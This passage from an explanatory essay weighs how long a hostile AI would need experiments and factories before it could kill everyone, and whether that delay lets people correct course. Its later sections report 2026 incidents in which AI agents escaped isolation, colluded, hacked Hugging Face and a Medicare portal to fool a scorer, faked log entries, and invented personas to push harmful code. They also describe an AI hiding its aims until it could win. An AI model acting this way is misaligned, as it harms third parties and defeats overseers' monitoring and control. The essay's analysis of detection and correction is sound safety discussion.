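But good employment figures wouldn't show that people were safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. This can happen partly because AI makes the remaining human work more productive, until little of that work is left. While wages were rising, they would look the same as in a future where AI kept helping workers indefinitely.

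Bad employment figures would also be ambiguous. If the number of employed young programmers fell sharply, AI might be replacing people in general, or programming might be disappearing as an occupation, as hand weaving did, while other jobs grew. Companies can also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Jedlička points out that the real cause may matter less politically than what the public believes the cause to be.

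Adoption figures usually count how many companies use AI, so they show little about who makes the decisions. A company that uses a chatbot to edit emails counts the same as one that lets an AI choose suppliers and fire staff. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring influence more directly, for example by tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AIs make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how complex new laws have become.

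Even these measures wouldn't show whether people could still reverse the change. One country might leave most of its decisions to AIs and be able to take them back within a year, while another that had delegated half as many might no longer be able to run its power grid without AIs. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which the loss of influence becomes critical as an open question.

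## How long experiments and factories would delay an AI

An AI that wanted to kill everyone and keep running afterward might have to wait until it had a weapon, which could take years of experiments to develop, and enough robots and factories to replace the people who maintain its computers. Sokolsky allows at least 30 years. The AI could work on both at once, so if the weapon took five years and the factories ten, it would be ready after ten years, not fifteen.

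### Thinking time and experiment time

Suppose people need T₀ years for a research project and spend a share f of that time on experiments and the rest on thinking. An AI that thinks s times as fast, and gets through the experiments k times as fast, would need T years:

T = T₀ × [(1 − f)/s + f/k]

Engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The table applies the formula to a 30-year project and an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as people.

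| Share of time people spend on experiments | Years if experiments go no faster (k = 1) | Years if experiments go five times as fast (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Half (f = 0.5) | About 15 | About 3 |
| Nine-tenths (f = 0.9) | About 27 | About 5.4 |

Experiments take up almost all of the remaining time. When f is 0.5, fifteen years of human thought shrink to five and a half days, so an AI that thought a million times as fast as a human would save less than a further week. Raising k from 5 to 10 would save a year and a half.

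Anything that shortens the experimental work, including skipping some of it, raises k. If an AI needs half as many experiments as people do and runs each one five times as fast, k is 10. Using fifty laboratories could bring k close to 50 if the experiments are independent, but if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, only one laboratory can work at a time.

The two sides disagree about f, the share of the time that experiments take, and k, how many times faster an AI would get through them than people do. An AI would need the full 30 years only if experiments took up nearly all of the time and went no faster than they do for people. To finish in one year, it would have to get through them about 15 times as fast if f is 0.5, or 27 times as fast if f is 0.9. Sokolsky's historical cases don't show what share of the time went to experiments.

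### Getting by with fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would hold an AI back. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the store. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes.

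They then list ways around the problem. An AI could find the answer in data people already have, or practice in a simulation, as some robots do. If it couldn't decide among its ten best guesses, it could build a device that would work whichever was right. It could also look for a quicker test, run many rough tests at once in place of one careful one, or combine several tests and separate the results afterward. It could also build tools to run experiments faster. For example, instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, it might order one bacterium with the genes to make them all.

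Scientists already run rough tests in parallel, and an AI that could easily analyze messy data would have more reason to do so. But the drug-making bacterium can't save any time until it works, and getting it to work might itself take many experiments. A device that works under every guess is practical when there are few guesses, but a design with six uncertain features and three possibilities for each would have to allow for 729 combinations.

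Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers release software that half works and fix it later because changes are easy. Probe engineers can't do that, so they plan much more carefully and pack many experiments into one mission. The comparison is good evidence that people use more trial and error than they need when they lose little by failing. It doesn't show that they could do without trial and error, since engineers test a probe's parts on Earth for years before launch.

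Their main historical case is Einstein's theory of general relativity. They say that no one tested the theory on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun in 1919 and found that the sun's gravity bent the stars' light as predicted. They argue that the wait didn't hold up science, because careful thinkers could tell before the eclipse that the theory was correct. It already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

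The dates need a correction, though it helps their argument. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, only three and a half years before the eclipse. The gap is eight years only if counted from 1911, when he published a prediction that was half the correct size. He found the right figure by thinking, before anyone had managed to measure the bending of light.

Even so, general relativity is an unusually favorable example. A few equations describe how gravity affects every planet and star, and astronomers had been recording planetary positions for centuries. An AI designing an artificial bacterium would have to predict how thousands of kinds of molecules affect one another, and nobody has measured most of those interactions. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a civilization with space flight could test relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites, but it would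 have had to develop rockets first.

Their other case is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. They report that its planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion, and that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment.

The Human Genome Project shows that people can find the slowest step in their research and speed it up. But the project still took 13 years, only two fewer than planned, because the better equipment arrived late. A laboratory can now sequence a person's genome in about a day. Sequencing was unusually well suited to being sped up because it repeats one kind of measurement an enormous number of times. An AI might make similar gains in other research that repeats a measurement, but it would gain less where it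 had to discover what to measure.

### What protein prediction replaced

Protein-structure prediction is the clearest example of computing replacing experiments. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years, but a program such as AlphaFold can now often predict it in minutes, so k is very large for that step.

However, AlphaFold 2 depended on earlier experiments, because it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that existing data can hold answers people haven't extracted. But no comparable collection exists for self-replicating machines, because nobody has built such a machine.

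Predicting a shape is also only one step in making a protein that does a job. The protein must survive in its surroundings and bind only to the right things, and somebody has to manufacture it. If finding shapes took a tenth of a project's experimental time, a perfect prediction program would save only that tenth.

A recent attempt to make proteins more cheaply shows how much testing an AI's designs can still need. An AI and a robotic laboratory developed a set of chemical recipes using one fluorescent protein. When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six, and a different test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), a summary of the project, says that AI models can generate designs but "ultimately biology still requires testing and iteration."

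### Laboratories that AIs direct

That project is also evidence about how fast an AI can experiment. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein from DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-open bacteria, without growing living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed them and measured how much protein each one made, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

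In six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plastic plates, each with 384 tiny wells. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method, and produced 27% more protein per liter. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the six main rounds had serious design flaws.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients, and partway through improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The results jumped in the round after those improvements, but that was also the first round in which GPT-5 had internet access and the paper describing the previous record, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the AI's own reasoning.

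The mixtures normally had to sit for 20 hours, so six rounds in a row required only five days of waiting, provided there were enough machines to run each round's plates together. The rest of the six months must have gone on tasks such as preparing materials, fixing problems and waiting for equipment. More robots and better planning could shorten much of that, but getting below five days would require a faster reaction or fewer rounds.

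A chemistry project by Google and the company Molecule.one began on October 2, 2026, and its AI took three days to propose a new reaction and a detailed plan, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*. On October 12, the AI spent 30 minutes planning 384 experiments. Human chemists adjusted the plan, the robots started two days later, and the AI finished analyzing the data six days after that. Planning the experiments 1,000 times as fast would have saved about half an hour out of more than a week.

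The experiments then failed because nearly all 384 contained two incompatible ingredients, which neither the AI nor the chemists had noticed, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. One experiment without the problem ingredient worked. The team replaced the ingredient and got 37 successes in 96 attempts, then six in seven, and by November 1 it had a reaction that worked with many starting materials.

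This is the kind of trial and error that Sokolsky describes, and it took one month. The AI couldn't predict that two ordinary chemicals were incompatible, which makes it hard to believe that current systems could design a microscopic factory without failed attempts. But the failure delayed the team by only days.

Some experiments are much quicker. Researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University developed a laboratory called PoLARIS that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials glow more brightly. Each experiment took six minutes on average, including the time to make a sample, measure it and choose the next recipe. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, the reactions took place inside tiny flowing droplets. An AI that could shrink its experiments in this way might reach a very high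 k, but this wouldn't shorten a test of whether a machine lasts for five years.

Automation usually brings more modest gains. *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*, a 2026 announcement from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), says that the laboratory's robot lets researchers do 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand. The k of 5 in the table is therefore plausible, though handling more samples doesn't make each one react faster. The laboratory's AI writes the robot's instructions, which could otherwise take a scientist and an engineer weeks. But R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot could fully carry out only two of the five test experiments.

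AI can already produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast involving 16 amino acids, and researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids for robots to test. People still did some of the physical work, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*.

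Experiments need less manual work from people than they used to, but they still need some. In November 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published AutoDNA, a system that can plan experiments and coordinate more than 20 kinds of laboratory instruments. It used 11,382 instrument operations to store data in DNA and read it back without errors. 中村 (2026) notes in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that people still restocked supplies and maintained the machines.

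People limited the goals of all these systems in advance and set up their equipment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that earlier laboratory systems of this kind don't amount to an unattended general scientist. A k from a chemistry experiment also can't be assumed to apply to an entirely new technology. But these results make it hard to argue that k must stay at 1, especially for an AI whose owners willingly give it a laboratory.

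### Practice, hidden knowledge and the limits of data

Another objection is that an AI would first need experience of the world to become good enough at such projects. This would make f larger in the formula, because some of what looks like thinking depends on having practiced. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AIs get good at what they practice, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practice most things. There is plenty of writing about how to negotiate a deal or run a company, but hardly any record of each step and its result. He compares training an AI on such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

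Reed doesn't think simulations would replace contact with the world. An AI inside a data center would have to judge its progress by test scores, and it might learn to score well without becoming more useful. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one programming test. An AI also can't simulate how customers will respond to a product if the customers don't yet know themselves.

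One reply is that an AI could learn on the job once it left the data center. Reed doubts that its designers could develop a good learning method without testing it on a wide range of real problems. He may be right about an AI whose makers keep it isolated, but companies are now putting AIs to work in the economy, and he expects this to continue. He also says that superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years.

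His argument therefore counts most against an AI that becomes superintelligent in secret and attacks as soon as it gets out, and much less against Karnofsky's AIs, which spend years doing useful work. The argument is also weaker for chemistry than for business, because a chemical reaction doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and an AI can practice in a robotic laboratory as much as the machines' time allows.

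On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives an example of knowledge that an AI couldn't find by reading. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. According to Smith, nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does this, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. To make its own advanced chips, an AI would have to get the mirrors from Zeiss or rediscover those tricks.

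Smith thinks AI may eventually make such knowledge easier to acquire. A company could record its workers with cameras and sensors, and an AI could use the recordings to suggest small improvements and test them. The company would still need the workers' cooperation, and many tests would fail, but AIs might learn in a few years what took a company decades to work out.

He also points out that when he was writing in 2026, most people still lived as they had before, even though an AI had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Productivity was growing well but not spectacularly, and AI hadn't disrupted employment much. This is evidence that great intellectual ability doesn't transform the physical world right away. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could also run robots and laboratories as well as people do, because no such AI exists yet.

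Smith considers the possibility that intelligence has diminishing returns. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, since a nearly round ball can't get much rounder. Even a perfect reasoner can't extract information that the data don't contain. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in today's measurements grows into a large error in the forecast. If much of biology is like that, an AI will have to keep running experiments. It could still run them much faster than people, and Smith expects that machines could bring huge gains without being much smarter than we are.

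### Factories that build factories

An AI that survived its own attack would have to replace the millions of workers in Sokolsky's pencil example. Several researchers think this might happen quickly, in what they call an industrial explosion, because robots could build more robots. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide the explosion into three phases. AIs first direct human workers, then robots take over the physical work and copy themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. The podcast includes the case that industry could eventually double every week.

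The estimates start with much slower growth. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about half as much value as their buildings and machines were worth. If they had put all of it into more buildings and machines, they would have doubled their stock of both in about two years. Better management by AIs might cut that to about one year. Another calculation assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night, twice as productively as an average worker. It does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Adding the cost and delay of building new factories raises the estimate to about a year.

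The pace could then pick up as people and AIs learned to make robots more cheaply. In the US economy as a whole, costs have halved for roughly every three doublings of cumulative research spending. If robot production followed the same pattern, its doubling time would halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. After about five and a half years, there would be roughly 4,000 times as many robots, doubling about every three weeks.

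A pattern from other industries may not hold for robots through twelve doublings in a row. The idea that doubling could take days or weeks also relies on the example of fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. The example shows that complicated physical things can copy themselves quickly, but not that something able to build a chip factory could do so.

In *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objects that robot production can't expand unless the industries that make the parts and mine and transport the materials expand too. She notes that CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next particle collider. She agrees that AI will soon outsmart people, but she expects the robot revolution to take decades at best.

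*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) answers part of this objection using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. The tables show, for instance, how much electricity and machinery went into making aluminum, and how much aluminum went into making aircraft. Binder assumes that AIs can control robots well enough to replace every worker, and calculates how fast all the industries could grow if they used their output to expand. He finds that physical production would double about once a year, or in well under two years counting construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

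Today's economy grows much more slowly, partly because new factories need new workers, and nobody can manufacture those. Binder's calculation includes supply chains, so he has a good answer to that point. He says less about planning and permission. He acknowledges that regulations would slow things down, but thinks some state or country would always allow the robots because they would make it so rich.

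His one-year figure also applies to an economy that is already automated, and getting there would take longer. He estimates that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and factories would be making tens of millions of robots within a few years. An AI trying to build the same things in secret would lack most of the money and labor available to a country investing openly in its industry.

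Current robot production is far below those numbers. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that it doubles about every three years on average across robot types. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output, although Epoch expects that limit to rise. Reaching ten million humanoids a year would take a little over nine doublings from current output. At the current average pace, that would take about 28 years, close to Sokolsky's estimate, but if production doubled every year it would take about nine. So his estimate looks reasonable if AI does little to speed up manufacturing, but much too long if Binder is right.

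Energy might limit growth more than robots do. Binder examines this possibility in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* using the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. A solar panel that takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than the panels can replace the energy used to make them. For a fully solar economy with current technology, the payback time is about 1.6 years.

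Most of the material in a solar panel helps it last for decades. A rapidly growing economy could use thin panels that last only a year, since it would soon have far more of them. With storage and power lines 1,000 kilometers long, such a system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Allowing for the factories that build it and the time needed to process materials, it could double in about 16 days. Other versions of the design, allowing for transport delays, would double in about ten days to a month.

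The design assumes abundant robots and decades of engineering advances, including a type of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale. The limit it gives is also only for energy. In the model of the present economy, free energy would cut the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then hold growth back. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and extra electricity couldn't replace parts such as the mirrors from Zeiss. The essay allows that robots and chips might be a tighter constraint.

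According to the forum post that shares Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because his tables can show that steel and electricity needn't cause a 30-year delay, but not when robots will be able to do an electrician's job or whether people will let AIs run most of the world's factories.

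### The estimates nobody has made

We can't tell from growth figures how long an AI would need to develop a particular weapon. An AI might produce an artificial bacterium that kills people while the economy hardly grew, or the economy could double many times without anyone producing one. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but have barely considered how difficult specific technologies would be to develop. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a fast-evolving civilization of AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch asks how anyone could know this without estimating how much work nanotechnology requires.

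Epoch proposes choosing one technology and defining it precisely, then specifying what the AIs can do, how many there are and what equipment they control. Researchers would then estimate how long those AIs would need to develop the technology, and vary the assumptions to see how much the estimate changes. Epoch could think of only one public example of this approach, Binder's work on energy.

Such forecasts have sometimes worked. Epoch gives the example of the rocket scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch admits that it picked successes. Even in this case the method had limits, because Tsiolkovsky was right about what was possible but couldn't use his equation to predict how long the rocket would take to build.

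Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch suggests first considering a billion AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Otherwise, the two sides would at least know which further abilities to argue about.

For the technologies in this dispute, that work would mean listing the experiments that an engineered virus or a self-replicating machine would need and working out which ones have to wait for the results of others. The virus and the machine might take very different amounts of time. Until somebody does this, Sokolsky's 30 years and Sable's three are both guesses about f and k.

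## Whether the delay would let people correct course

If an AI needs years of experiments before it could kill everyone, people have years in which to catch it. This gives critics of the extinction case a strong argument. An AI that has to experiment will sometimes fail, and its failures will leave evidence, such as a broken machine or a server doing work that nobody ordered. People would notice some of this evidence while the AI was still too weak to defeat them, and they would then fix the AI or switch it off.

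Even poor monitoring would probably catch an AI that needed a lot of practice, which supports the critics. Suppose an AI has to make ten risky attempts before it can do something reliably, and people have a 20% chance of noticing each one. The chance that they miss all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty attempts, it falls to about 1%.

This assumes that each attempt gives people a fresh chance. If nobody monitors the computers the AI practices on, people may miss the twentieth attempt for the same reason they missed the first. They also have to understand what they see and act on it.

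### Learning from intermediate systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that people can make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appear. They expect many AIs to be about as powerful as Microsoft, which would be hard to shut off but couldn't take over the world. Such intermediate systems could do real harm but not defeat humanity, so people could study how they go wrong and adjust the next ones. Barnett and colleagues add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing them and patching the faults it found.

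Governments can see what a large company like Microsoft is doing wrong and still spend years in court trying to change it. If an AI were that hard to control, people could learn about its faults without being able to correct them. The most useful intermediate systems would be weaker ones that fail visibly while people can still retrain or replace them.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests ways to use the delay. Cheap, fast language models could check a more capable AI's messages and memories for signs of malice. Each generation of AIs could also help researchers make the next one safe.

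### Why an AI might give no warning

People who expect extinction reply that an AI able to plan would choose when to take risks. It might behave well until it expected to win, so that people never saw a failed attack. In the meantime, it could practice by running experiments for its employer, like Karnofsky's AIs. The laboratory's records might look the same for years whether or not the AI meant to misuse what it learned.

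The reply works better for some abilities than for others. An AI could learn a lot of biology as part of its job, but no employer would ask it to practice seizing a power grid. It would also have to start hiding its aims before it was good at doing so, so people should catch some AIs lying before any become skilled at it.

But what people learn from the clumsy AIs may not apply to the skilled ones. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this in their argument about the first critical try, but Kraus objects that they don't clearly explain why they expect such a sharp divide between AIs that people can safely test and AIs that could kill everyone. If progress is gradual, a safety method that worked on one AI will probably work on the next, though small changes can add up over several generations if nobody rechecks the method. Three incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about how well people detect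 and correct such problems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Agents are AIs that carry out multi-step tasks, usually by operating a computer.) OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

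In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behavior for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the permitted way. The agents were looking for clues at Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them anyway.

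OpenAI says it had warnings well before July. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and staff traced it to the security test but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an internal service failed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut the service down, made repairs over two days and resumed testing on July 7.

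Agents reached the internet again on July 8 by a new route, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported an attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and began to contain them, only on July 20, after another alert. That was 12 days after the agents had got out and about eight weeks after staff had first seen the behavior.

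The agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems, downloaded four private collections of code and read a limited amount of internal data. They also proposed a change to the company's private code, but it never reached a released product.

The critics are right that early attempts leave evidence. These agents set off several alarms, and OpenAI says the safeguards in its released products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. But the evidence didn't lead to an adequate response. The staff who investigated the June alarm knew about the message board, yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand its significance in early July. The repairs closed the routes the agents had used, but the agents found another within about a day of testing resuming.

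The incident is weaker evidence about an AI that hides its intentions from people. The agents did try to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained small faked entries. But in every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. An AI trying to avoid human attention would presumably have set off fewer alarms.

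The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze most of it. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. If people need AIs to tell them what other AIs are doing, at least some AIs must already be trustworthy.

The agents' behavior also gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that copies would work together. Agents with different tasks cooperated for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This weakens the objection that copies would look after only their own scores. But OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and the agents all stood to gain from fooling the same scorer. Keeping a conspiracy together for years would also be much harder than cooperating for days.

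### The Medicare portal

On June 18, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. When a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, refused some of its requests for information, the agent broke in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

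The response took much longer than the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents the government gave to parliament on November 23. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, up to 55 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days, until September 10, and then emailed an address where the public can report security problems. The Australian agency read the message the next day, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening.

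ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister said investigators would look into why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

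The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to search its old records, and the search uncovered the Medicare breach. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. This helps the critics' case, because one visible failure can expose many others that nobody had noticed. But the search was possible only because the agents had run on OpenAI's computers, which kept records. A developer would have no such records if an AI had copied itself onto stolen machines.

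### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was much quicker to catch unauthorized actions by agents it was testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 such actions against real people and organizations.

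Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used things an earlier one had left online. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited what it had posted earlier to make it look harmless.

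The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The activity began on July 25, and a security alert went off on the morning of July 28. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has since begun to tighten its controls on internet access, introduce monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and check that its tasks have permitted solutions.

Of the three incidents, this one best supports the critics, because AISI needed only three days to detect the activity and an hour to stop it. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on alert people. The agent also tried to deceive people, which the investigators at OpenAI hadn't seen. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in an exercise, so these attempts may not show that it would knowingly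 deceive real people.

AISI's explanation also supports the worry that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved, which shows that a safety judgment can become wrong without any sudden change.

### Pauses and repairs

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and of the models it had built from that one. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

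Training resumed on October 1, this time without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the new environment, and it fixed the flaws they found. These included new routes to the internet and ways for agents to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23.

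OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

The Australian government set up a taskforce and decided to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. It is considering requiring that security incidents involving AI be reported, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

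One can read all this as evidence that correction works. People discovered each problem before it caused a disaster, and OpenAI spent time and money dealing with it. By October, it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behavior. The shelved release is especially encouraging because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and held back a product it could have sold.

The same events can also be read as evidence that a delay might not be enough for people to correct course. OpenAI's agents got past its restrictions in May, June and July, and another model did so in September, after two months of repairs. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production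 safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

The pauses were also short, with the September one lasting less than a month. METR thinks a full investigation of an incident should establish whether particular training caused the misbehavior and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. It says this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Cutting off internet access makes an escape harder, but it doesn't explain why the agents kept trying to get out or stop them from trying again.

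Competition gives companies a reason to hurry, because a rival can catch up while they pause training. That may be why OpenAI resumed its security tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, though OpenAI doesn't give that reason in its report. AISI was also slow to update its precautions, even though it has no product to sell. So removing competition might make correction faster but still not reliable.

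How reassuring these incidents are depends on how long an AI would need. Detection took between three days and about eight weeks, and Australia didn't take the portal offline until 89 days after the break-in. An AI that needed 30 years of experiments would be in great danger from people who responded that quickly, but one that needed only a few weeks might finish before they understood what was happening. These comparisons also leave out any attempts that nobody has detected.

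Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, gives her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one people get. She could be right if the next generation of AIs is much better at concealment. But OpenAI's September incident was another, smaller warning, and it came within a month of her post.

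### Before the first superhuman AI

Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have neglected what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. In their story, the makers of an AI called Sable do no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects that an AI caused the epidemic it starts. Kraus finds this implausible. He expects job losses, scams, autonomous weapons and perhaps bioterrorism to alarm the public long before a superhuman AI is built, and governments might respond with anything from modest rules to a treaty against building superintelligence.

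Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks." Kraus says that assessing such a sweeping claim would take a book of its own. The events of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face for several days without realizing that its own agents had carried it out, so people can overlook an AI's part in an attack. But OpenAI worked it out within a week of Hugging Face's announcement and told the public the next day, whereas Sable keeps its secret for years.

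Alarm also has to lead to measures that address the danger. Australia's plans to protect its data and require companies to report incidents should make break-ins less harmful and easier to discover, but neither would stop a company from building a superintelligence. The reporting requirement might still help indirectly, because a government that hears about every serious incident can better judge when stronger rules are necessary.

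### Whether the argument can be refuted

Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about AIs weaker than a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI's bad behavior as evidence of alien motives, and say that an AI that behaves well was trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

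The lack of a timetable makes this problem worse. If everyone is still alive in 2040, or even in 2060, a defender can still say that no AI has been capable enough yet.

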